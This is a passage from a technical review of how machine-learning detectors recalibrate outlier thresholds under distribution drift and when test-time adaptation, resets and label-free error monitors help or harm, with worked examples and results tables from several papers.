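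These figures may reflect the choice of calibration data more than a changing environment. The stale threshold came from training data, and the fresh one came from held-out data in the same benchmarks. Detectors tend to fit the data they were built on more closely than new data, so training inputs can look unusually familiar even when the environment hasn't changed. Balachandran says that a deployment has only training data, but developers can hold some back, as Bates and colleagues do.

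*When Normality Shifts* (Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence about drift, using audio. It tests a detector that flags a recording as synthetic if it differs too much from genuine speech. The threshold was set to flag 1% of a separate set of genuine recordings, but the detector flagged 20.2% of genuine recordings in a later collection with different source material and lossy compression.

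### Recalibrating on unlabelled inputs

Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, study *prediction sets* under shift in a stream without outliers. A prediction set is a list of classes that should include the right one for, say, 90% of images. When they set the cut-off on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied it to sketches, the lists included the right class for 64% of images with one method and 38% with another.

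Their correction, QTC (quantile thresholded confidence), compares the model's confidence on old and new images. For a 10% error limit, it works as follows:

1. Find the confidence value that 10% of the new images fall below.
2. Count the share of old images that fall below the same value.
3. Set the cut-off on the labelled old images with that share as the error limit, and use it on the new images.

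If 10% of the sketches have a confidence below 0.3 but only 3% of the photographs do, QTC calibrates for a 3% error on the photographs. It makes a similar estimate from the high-confidence end and uses the smaller of the two. QTC narrowed the gap considerably on sketches, artwork and unfamiliar animal breeds, and nearly closed it in some cases. Yilmaz and Heckel prove that QTC works in a two-class model where one feature always predicts the class and the other becomes more or less reliable. They also say that no method can guarantee the result from unlabelled data in general. QTC would fail, for example, if the model made more mistakes on the new images but stayed just as confident.

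A simple counterpart for outlier detection is to flag a fixed share of the recent stream, such as the least familiar 1%. If every input is familiar, the false-alarm rate stays at 1% no matter how much fog has lowered the scores. But if 5% of the inputs are outliers, this method can catch at most one in five of them.

Niekurzak and colleagues tried this rule and a more robust one, using scores that are higher for less familiar inputs. The second rule measures how many typical spreads the old threshold lies from the median of the calibration scores, and places the new threshold the same number of the stream's own spreads from the stream's median. For example, if the old median is 0, the spread is 1 and the threshold is 3, a stream with a median of 2 and a spread of 1.5 gets a threshold of 2 + 3 × 1.5 = 6.5. A few outliers hardly move a median, and the rule coped well with up to 10% outliers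 when the recording conditions stayed the same.

On the later collection, recalibrating without labels brought the false-alarm rate back to about 1%, but the detector caught far less synthetic speech. The shift had also made the detector worse at ranking synthetic speech above real speech, which changing the threshold cannot fix. The *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal, rose from 8.5% to 22.1%.

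### CDC: allowing for outliers in the stream

Balachandran's method, CDC (certified decontaminated calibration), sets a threshold on a stream that may contain both drift and outliers. It has a false-alarm limit α and a permitted failure chance η, and processes the latest n inputs as follows:

1. Calculate each input's p-value against the old calibration set, and count those above ½.
2. Estimate the share of outliers as π̂ = 1 − 2 × count / n.
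3. Add a margin of 2√(log(2/η)/(2n)) to get an upper estimate, π_up.
4. Set the threshold that flags a share α(1 − π_up) − ε of these inputs, where ε = √(log(2/η)/(2n)) + 1/n.
5. Apply this threshold to the next batch, then repeat.

The estimate works because, without drift, about half of the familiar inputs have p-values above ½, while most outliers have p-values below it. Suppose 4,000 inputs include 200 obvious outliers, and α and η are both 10%. About 1,900 p-values are above ½, so π̂ is 5% and π_up is 8.9%. CDC then flags about 286 inputs, or 7.2%. If these include all 200 outliers, the other 86 are false alarms, a rate of 2.3% among the 3,800 familiar inputs.

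Drift usually makes familiar inputs look stranger, which lowers their p-values and raises the estimate. If only 40% of the familiar inputs have p-values above ½, π_up rises to about 28%, and CDC flags only 5.2% of the stream. The estimate is then far too high, but this error reduces false alarms.

The proof for the limit needs π_up to be at least the true share π. Familiar inputs make up a share 1 − π of the stream, so even if every alarm is false, the false-alarm rate is at most α(1 − π_up)/(1 − π), which is then no more than α. To ensure this, Balachandran assumes that

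(1 − π) · d ≥ π · k

where d is how far the share of familiar inputs with p above ½ has fallen below one half, and k is the share of outliers with p above ½. In words, drift must raise the estimate by at least as much as familiar-looking outliers lower it. An operator can't check this without labels.

A violation does little harm when outliers are rare. With 10% outliers, even an estimate of zero would allow at most 11.1% false alarms instead of 10%. With 50% outliers, a wrong estimate could double the false-alarm rate, but CDC would be of little use even with a correct estimate, because it could flag only 5% of the stream and so at most a tenth of the outliers. An operator can also skip the estimate and set π_up by policy, for example at 10%. The false-alarm limit then holds for any kind of outlier, as long as outliers make up no more than 10% of the stream.

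The proof also assumes that the recent inputs and the next ones are independent draws from the same mixture. A sudden fog bank breaks this assumption until foggy images fill the window. Bursts of similar inputs also break it, and Balachandran derives a wider margin for them. With 4,000 inputs in bursts of up to 100, the margin is about 40 percentage points, so under a 10% limit the detector would never flag anything. Strict limits delay the first alarm even when inputs are independent. With a 10% chance of failure, a 1% limit requires a window of more than 15,000 inputs before CDC can raise an alarm.

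In Balachandran's experiments, CDC's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%, against a limit of 10%. CDC did about equally well on bursty streams without the wider margin. In the median case, it caught 67% as many outliers as a threshold set on fresh familiar data, so if that threshold caught 60% of outliers, CDC would catch about 40%. Some of this loss occurred because CDC was stricter than necessary, raising less than half of the permitted false alarms on average. Leaving out the margin on the outlier share increased the median from 67% to 71% and the average false-alarm rate from 4.2% to 4.5%.

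These averages cover 1,695 runs in which at most 10% of the inputs were outliers and the stale threshold exceeded its limit by at least a fifth. They exclude runs with little drift, where CDC's assumption is hardest to satisfy. The drift in these runs was again the difference between training and held-out data, so the results don't show how well CDC would work with fog or a new camera.

### When drift and outliers look the same

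Some of CDC's loss of detection power is unavoidable. Balachandran proves this by constructing two situations that produce identical scores. In the first, the familiar inputs have drifted and there are no outliers. In the second, nothing has drifted, but there are outliers whose scores match those of the least familiar 10% of ordinary inputs. The table shows both situations for 1,000 inputs, with a 10% limit on false alarms and 5% outliers in the second.

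| | Harmless drift | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | 1,000 | 950 |
| Outliers | 0 | 50 |
| Inputs below the old threshold | 145, all familiar | 95 familiar and 50 outliers |
| Best response | Lower the threshold and flag 100 | Keep the threshold and flag all 145 |

A rule that sees only the scores has to respond in the same way to both. To stay within the limit in the first case, it can flag at most 100 inputs. In the second case, outliers make up the same proportion at every score below the old threshold, so flagging 100 of those 145 inputs catches 100/145, or 69%, of the outliers. In general, a rule that is safe under harmless drift can catch at most

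α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the outliers in the second case.

The inequality holds when checked by hand. Any threshold above the old one flags all 145 inputs and more, which breaks the limit in the first case. A rule that flags some other range of scores does no better, because it either flags the same mixture or raises alarms where there are no outliers. The drift in the example is also mild, raising the false-alarm rate at the old threshold from 10% to 14.5%, less than the 19.4% that Balachandran measured.

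The next table gives the ceiling for two limits on false alarms. The last column shows the median share of outliers that CDC caught in tests under the 10% limit, relative to the share caught with a threshold set on fresh familiar data.

| Outliers in the stream | Ceiling, 10% limit | Ceiling, 1% limit | CDC, relative to fresh threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 50% | 81% |
| 5% | 69% | 17% | 75% |
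| 10% | 53% | 9% | 54% |

CDC can exceed the ceiling because the outliers in the tests were easier to recognise than those in the proof. CDC's overall 67% is close to the 69% ceiling, but Balachandran acknowledges that, for the same reason, this isn't evidence that CDC is nearly optimal.

His remark that the example in the proof violates CDC's assumption about drift and familiar-looking outliers looks mistaken. All the outliers in the example have p-values of about 0.1 or less, so none lowers the estimate, and the assumption holds in both situations. CDC stays within the limit in both but misses some outliers. The theorem shows that without labels or further assumptions, a safe rule can't be guaranteed to catch more outliers than the ceiling allows, but it doesn't support his conclusion elsewhere that limiting false alarms requires CDC's assumption.

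Balachandran notes that using two indistinguishable situations is a classical technique in statistics, dating back to Peter Huber's work in 1965. The measurements of CDC, however, come only from Balachandran's single-author preprint.

### Assumptions and labels that escape the ceiling

The proof covers rules that use only the scores. A Chinese sign and a pedestrian in fog can have the same score but look nothing alike, so a detector that also uses the features might separate them. It would still need an assumption about how drift can change the inputs, because a strange image could in principle show a familiar class under new conditions. A rule that had to control the false-alarm rate under every conceivable drift could never flag more than 10% of a stream. If 20% of the inputs were outliers, it would miss at least half of them, however obvious they were.

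An engineer who knows the equipment may be able to rule out some kinds of drift. If fog had never pushed more than 12% of familiar inputs below the old threshold, and 145 of 1,000 inputs now fell below it, the engineer would have reason to suspect outliers but couldn't tell from the count which inputs they were. If every outlier scores lower than every familiar input, even after drift, the operator can put the threshold between the two groups.

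A few labels may be enough to distinguish the two situations. If an expert checks ten random inputs from the 145 below the old threshold, all ten will be familiar in the first case. In the second, the chance of finding no outlier among them is about 1%. The systems that use expert labels to limit misses already have every flagged input checked, so they can count their false alarms as they run.

Setting a reliable new threshold takes more labels than telling these two cases apart. If experts label randomly chosen inputs from the current stream until they have 99 familiar ones, the scores of those 99 can serve as a new calibration set. The conformal guarantee then holds again on average, until conditions change.

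## How can an operator decide whether to adapt or leave the model fixed?

A valid threshold limits the errors of whichever model is running, but it doesn't show whether updating that model is worthwhile. Many of the failures described so far began when a system learned from the wrong inputs, but an experiment on sensor data suggests that adaptation can be unsafe even when a perfect filter keeps the outliers out.

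### A perfect filter doesn't guarantee a benefit

In *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested anomaly detectors on time series such as readings from servers, spacecraft and water-treatment plants. Each detector is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It is trained on normal data, so it should reconstruct normal readings well and anomalies badly. The reconstruction error is the anomaly score, so a higher score here means a less familiar input. Computing this error requires no labels, so it can also be used to train the network during use.

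Mao and colleagues ran three copies of each detector through the same stream:

- The **frozen** copy never changed.
- The **practical** copy learned from every point that scored below a fixed cut-off, the 95th percentile of its scores on validation data.
- The **oracle** copy learned only from points that the benchmark's labels mark as normal.

The two adapting copies had the same starting weights, optimiser and update schedule, and all three copies scored each stretch of data before any update on it. The oracle copy needs the labels, so no operator could run it. It was included to show how much a better choice of inputs would help. Nine datasets, four optimiser settings and five random seeds gave 180 comparisons. The metric was the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises, across all thresholds, what share of flagged points are real anomalies. A "clear gain" is an improvement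 of more than 0.005 (half a percentage point) over the frozen copy.

The oracle copy made a clear gain in 90 of the 180 comparisons, while the practical copy did so in only 27. The oracle copy's median effect was 0.0033, and its effects ranged from −0.217 to +0.584. The table gives these effects in percentage points.

| Dataset | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GECCO | +44.7 | +12.3 | +58.4 |
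| PUMP | +32.8 | +25.0 | +41.3 |
| PSM | +12.4 | −2.3 | +24.7 |
| SWAT | +12.2 | +7.2 | +15.0 |
| SMD | +2.1 | 0.0 | +6.1 |
| MSL | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| SMAP | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Genesis | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Daphnet | −8.8 | −21.7 | 0.0 |

Whether adaptation produced a clear gain depended mostly on the dataset. All 20 combinations of optimiser and seed produced one on GECCO, PUMP and SWAT, and none did on Daphnet, Genesis, MSL and SMAP. The figure of one half therefore reflects these nine datasets more than adaptation in general. Mao and colleagues give a 95% interval of 19% to 81% for the share of comparisons in which neither adapting copy made a clear gain. An operator whose data resemble Daphnet (movement recordings from patients with Parkinson's disease) probably can't get a clear gain by trying another optimiser.

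In all 180 comparisons, the updates lowered reconstruction error on the normal data, as intended, but detection got worse in 75 of them. Detection depends on how normal points rank against anomalies, and the training signal doesn't control that ranking. Suppose a normal reading scores 2.0 and an anomaly 2.5. If updates on normal data lower these scores to 1.5 and 1.2, the error on normal data has fallen, but the anomaly now scores as less anomalous than the normal reading.

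Mao and colleagues checked this explanation on the hardest points, which are normal points with high scores and anomalies with low scores. The oracle copy gained more where updates lowered the scores of these normal points more than those of the anomalies, with a rank correlation of about 0.74 over all comparisons. Within single datasets, the correlation was only 0.1 to 0.15. The explanation therefore fits the differences between datasets, but the evidence is only correlational, and an operator would need labels to compare these score changes in advance. The study also covers only reconstruction-based detectors.

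### When standing still is costly

Leaving a model fixed can also be a serious mistake. Detectors of AI-generated images learn the traces that known image generators leave behind, and a new generator may leave different ones. In *Test-Time Curriculum for Open-Set AIGC Detection* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), adaptation raised a detector's balanced accuracy on images from the generator FLUX from 50.6% to 99.1%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on real and on generated images, so guessing gives 50%.

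Their method, Test-Time Curriculum, takes a large unlabelled collection and works in three rounds:

1. Predict whether each image is real or generated at several image sizes, and average the results.
2. Keep the predictions with at least 90% confidence, in equal numbers for "real" and "generated". If one group is larger, use its least certain members.
3. Train the detector on these predictions as if they were labels, with a penalty for moving away from the original weights.
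4. Repeat with confidence limits of 80% and then 70%.

A check that needs no labels skips or undoes an update if the predictions drift severely or their confidence collapses. The next table shows balanced accuracy on four collections. The middle column is for DDA, another detector that stays frozen. DDA starts from the same network and training data, but its developers matched the real and generated training images more closely.

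| Collection | Frozen | Frozen, better training (DDA) | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGCDetect | 81.6% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| AIGI-Holmes | 82.9% | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| Chameleon | 62.4% | 82.4% | 91.1% |
| AIGCGuard | 60.6% | 77.2% | 78.4% |

Better training alone closes much of the gap. On AIGCGuard, which contains images from 40 recent generators, it helps almost as much as adaptation. An operator with access to the training data should therefore compare adaptation with retraining as well as with leaving the model fixed. The last column also includes the benefit of combining several image sizes at prediction time. With a single size, adaptation raised accuracy on AIGI-Holmes from 82.9% to 92.9%.

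The choice of method matters at least as much as the decision to adapt. On AIGCDetect, Tent and SAR reduced the same detector to roughly chance level, and EATA made it much worse. CoTTA and T3A improved it, but only by two to three points.

Test-Time Curriculum is also easier to control than a method that updates after every batch, because it adapts once on a stored collection and the operator can inspect the adapted model before using it. Zhang and colleagues found that adapting on 10,000 images took 0.79 hours on one graphics processor and reached 94.5% accuracy on AIGCDetect, while adapting on the full collection took 11.2 hours. Accuracy was almost the same on images not used for adaptation.

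### Skipping updates that change nothing

Methods that reset the model for each input let the operator decide each time whether to adapt. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied this choice for CLIP with test-time prompt tuning in *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*. An update helps only if it corrects a wrong prediction. On ImageNet and the EuroSAT satellite images, more than 90% of updates either didn't change whether the prediction was right or made a right prediction wrong.

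Their rule, cross-augmentation similarity, compares the prediction p₀ for the original image with the predictions p_i for altered copies of it, keeping only the most confident copies:

α = Σ_i w_i · [copy i gets the same class as the original], with w_i = cos(p_i, p₀) / Σ_j cos(p_j, p₀)

The bracket is 1 if the classes match and 0 otherwise. The system skips the update if α is at or above a cut-off. Suppose three copies have cosine similarities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 to the original, and only the last gets a different class from the original. Then α is 1.9/2.5, or 0.76. Because the weights add up to one, α is always 1 when every copy gets the same class as the original, however much the probabilities differ. This is odd, because Jiang and colleagues added the similarities to catch copies that get the same class but different probabilities.

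On ImageNet, the rule still separated useful updates from the rest with an AUROC of 91.1%, compared with 57.3% for the energy score and 63.8% for MCM, the CLIP detector. How unfamiliar an image looks is therefore a poor guide to whether an update will help. With the new rule, the system could skip about 85% of updates without losing accuracy. It still has to run the network on the altered copies to calculate α, so skipping an update saves only the gradient step.

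The rule is probably better at finding updates that change nothing than at telling good changes from bad ones, since copies are likely to disagree whether a change is good or bad. On a set of pet photographs, skipping updates at random gave an average accuracy of 87.6%, slightly higher than the rule's 87.3%. That could happen if updates did more harm than good on those photographs and the rule kept the harmful ones.

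### Betting on a shift

When updates carry over from one input to the next, the operator needs evidence about the stream as a whole. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, collect this evidence by betting imaginary money that the model's entropies have changed. Their method, POEM, first records the entropies of the original model on held-out familiar images, which need no labels. It starts with a stake of 1 and then handles each input as follows:

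1. Make a prediction and calculate its entropy.
2. Find u, the share of the held-out entropies that are no larger. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5.
3. Multiply the stake by 1 + ε(u − 0.5). The number ε, between −2 and 2, is the bet, and the method must choose it before it sees u.
4. Calculate a corrected rank, Q(u) = ½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u, and look up the held-out entropy at that rank.
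5. Update the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers to bring the input's entropy closer to that value.
6. Adjust ε in the direction that would have won more money on past inputs.

With ε = 1, an input with u = 0.9 multiplies the stake by 1.4, and one with u = 0.2 multiplies it by 0.7. If the entropies haven't changed, the average factor is exactly 1 for any ε, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however long the stream runs. If fog raised every u to 0.8, a constant bet of ε = 1 would multiply the stake by 1.3 each time and take it past 20 after 12 inputs.

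The bet, ε, also controls the size of the update. At ε = 1, an input at the 90th percentile gets a target at the 85.5th, so the update lowers its entropy a little. At ε = 0, Q(u) equals u, so the target is the input's current entropy and the model stays the same. If the entropies have become too low, ε turns negative and the targets are higher than the current values. Tent, by contrast, lowers entropy even when the data distribution has not shifted.

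On uncorrupted ImageNet images, ε stayed near zero and POEM hardly changed the model. The competing methods also kept their accuracy on these images but, unlike POEM, tended to worsen calibration. On the most severe corruptions, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for EATA, the next best method. On a ResNet-50, POEM's lead over EATA was only 0.3 percentage points.

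A change in entropy isn't always a reason to adapt. Bar and colleagues warn that label shift alone could trigger needless updates, for example if a class that is difficult for the model becomes more common. Their set-up also assumes that every input is an altered version of a familiar one. A run of inputs from unknown classes would probably raise the entropies as fog does, and POEM would then make the model more confident about them. The bet can also miss a real change. If half of the values of u moved close to 0 and half close to 1, their average would still be 0.5 and the bet would gain nothing on average.

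### Watching the error rate without labels

An operator who has decided to adapt still needs to know if the model later gets worse. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, estimate a lower limit on the model's error rate from unlabelled inputs. Their alarm concerns the whole model, whereas an OOD alarm concerns one input. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, set aside labelled familiar examples (1,000 in their tests) and find the uncertainty cut-off that best separates the original model's wrong predictions from its right ones. Uncertainty here is one minus the largest class probability.
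2. Record the share of these examples that are above the cut-off although the prediction is right.
3. After each update, run the adapted model on the same examples and choose a new cut-off.
4. Take the share of all stream inputs so far that were above the current cut-off, and subtract the share from step 2.
5. Subtract a margin for sampling error that holds at every moment, and raise the alarm if the result exceeds the original error rate by more than a tolerance, such as five points.

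Suppose 8% of the old examples were uncertain but right, and 40% of the stream is above the cut-off. The estimated error rate is at least 40% − 8% = 32%, before the margin. With an original error rate of 20% and a limit of 25%, this estimate is well above the limit. Schirmer and colleagues allowed a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The estimate is valid only if

uncertain but right (stream) ≤ uncertain but right (old data) + confident but wrong (stream)

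where each term is a share of inputs. Suppose blur makes the model less certain without making it wrong, so that the first share rises from 8% to 30%, while only 2% of inputs are confident mistakes. The estimate is then 20 points too high, and the alarm may sound for a model that works well. Checking the assumption requires labels from the stream, so an operator can't confirm it from the monitor's own numbers.

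In the tests, the assumption mostly held for adapted models. The monitor raised no alarm on unchanged ImageNet images and raised one within 25 steps under the most severe noise. It also detected a deliberately collapsed version of Tent that gave every image the same class. Such a model is very confident but gets nearly all of the labelled examples wrong, so the best cut-off in step 3 would flag almost everything. An operator who has those examples could detect the same collapse just by checking the adapted model's accuracy on them.

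Uncertainty worked badly for methods that adapt only the last layer, including T3A. The estimate became so loose that the alarm failed under severe shifts. The distance to the nearest class prototype worked better. The monitor can also react slowly because it averages over the whole stream. If a model has an error rate of 20% on the first 10,000 inputs and 60% after that, the average passes 25% only after more than 1,400 further inputs, even if every error is known.

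Schirmer and colleagues intend the alarm as a signal to take the model offline and retrain it. An alarm doesn't mean that the operator should switch back to the frozen model, because they compare the current error rate with the original one on familiar data, not with the frozen model's error rate on today's inputs. In thick fog, the adapted model might exceed the limit and still do better than the frozen model.

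### What resets achieve

A less demanding precaution is to restore the original weights on a schedule, whether or not anything looks wrong. *RDumb* tested this on streams of 7.5 million ImageNet images, in which one corruption gradually changes into the next, as fog might turn into rain. The method uses EATA's loss without its weight penalty and restores the original weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. The table gives a ResNet-50's average accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

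| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation statistics | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| EATA without the penalty | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| The same, with resets | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

On the medium streams, adding resets to a method that had failed almost completely made it the best in the table. Among earlier methods that use a training loss, only EATA outperformed the frozen ResNet-50 throughout. On a vision transformer, EATA also fell below the frozen model, scoring 38.5% against 42.0%. With resets, the transformer reached 50.2%.

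Resetting the model sacrifices little accuracy here because adaptation is fast. On corruptions not used in the main tests, the method's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then fell more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy on those corruptions was similar with a reset every 1,000 batches (46.7%) or every 2,000 (46.4%), but dropped to 42.1% with a reset every 125.

Later work has found weaknesses in resetting the model on a fixed schedule. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* shows large drops in accuracy immediately after each reset, which are not visible in a long-run average. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) varied how long each corruption lasted on the hard streams. Scheduled resets then lowered the accuracy of ROID, which already blends its weights with the original ones, from 16.5%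 to 16.0%.

Their alternative averages the logits over each batch and measures how strongly the resulting prediction favours a few classes. If this concentration rises above its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, and it resets more layers when the excess is larger. It also pulls important weights back towards their average from earlier in the stream. Together these changes raised ROID's accuracy on the streams of varying length to 21.6%. A batch that contains only a few classes can trigger an unnecessary reset, but in one test, settings that allowed more unnecessary resets improved accuracy.

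The method in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) adjusts the updates when the model starts to drift towards collapse. In Lim and colleagues' tests, it outperformed the frozen model at all three levels of difficulty, though by only three points on the easy streams.

These streams contain only known classes, so the results don't show how resets affect outlier detection. Restoring the weights also changes the scores, so an operator should save a threshold with the original weights and restore both together. Any memory bank must be reset separately, or its earlier errors will remain.

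### A fair trial

The most useful comparison is between the adapting model and a frozen copy that receives the same inputs at the same time. Mao and colleagues' design includes this comparison, and a deployed system can make it by running both models but acting on only one. A third copy that changes only its normalisation statistics is also worth adding, because that simple correction beat the frozen model at every level in the *RDumb* tests.

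Comparing the adapted and frozen copies requires labels only for a sample of the inputs on which they disagree, because inputs on which they give the same answer can't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the copies disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 inputs, and experts label a random 200 of those. If the adapted copy is right on 110, the frozen one on 60 and neither on 30, adaptation has raised accuracy by about 2.5 points, give or take 1.2. Operators can compare alarms the same way, by labeling inputs that only one copy flags. This measures the difference in misses between the copies, but estimating the total number of misses also requires checking a random sample of the inputs that both accept.

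The test stream should keep its natural order and its natural share of outliers, since shuffling breaks up bursts and many benchmarks contain far too many outliers. The batch size should also match real use. In Lim and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell as batches shrank from 128 images to 16.

The operator must choose all the settings before seeing any test labels. *RDumb* chose its reset interval using four corruptions excluded from its main tests. Lim and colleagues chose their settings using 5% of one held-out hard stream and kept them for every test. This is reasonably strict, although their largest gains were also on hard streams. The operator also needs to run the competing methods, because published results can differ widely. On the hard streams, Lim and colleagues measured 0.8% for EATA, while *RDumb* reports 8.7%, even though the two papers have nearly the same results for the frozen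 model and for scheduled resets.

A method that does well in a short trial can also fail later. On a stream of 750,000 images, EATA without its penalty looked stable at 43.8% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model. On the longer medium streams, its accuracy averaged 1.1%. A trial should therefore include the return of earlier conditions and report accuracy and alarm rates over time, with the worst stretch as well as the average.

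Finally, the trial should measure delay and memory on the equipment that will run the system, with any safeguards included. A gradient step needs memory for the network's intermediate results, which an ordinary prediction can discard. A method that updates only on some inputs responds more slowly to those inputs, so an average response time can hide the longest delays. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor runs the model on 1,000 labelled examples after each update. With batches of 64, that adds about 16 predictions for every input in the stream, unless the operator recalculates the cut-off less often.
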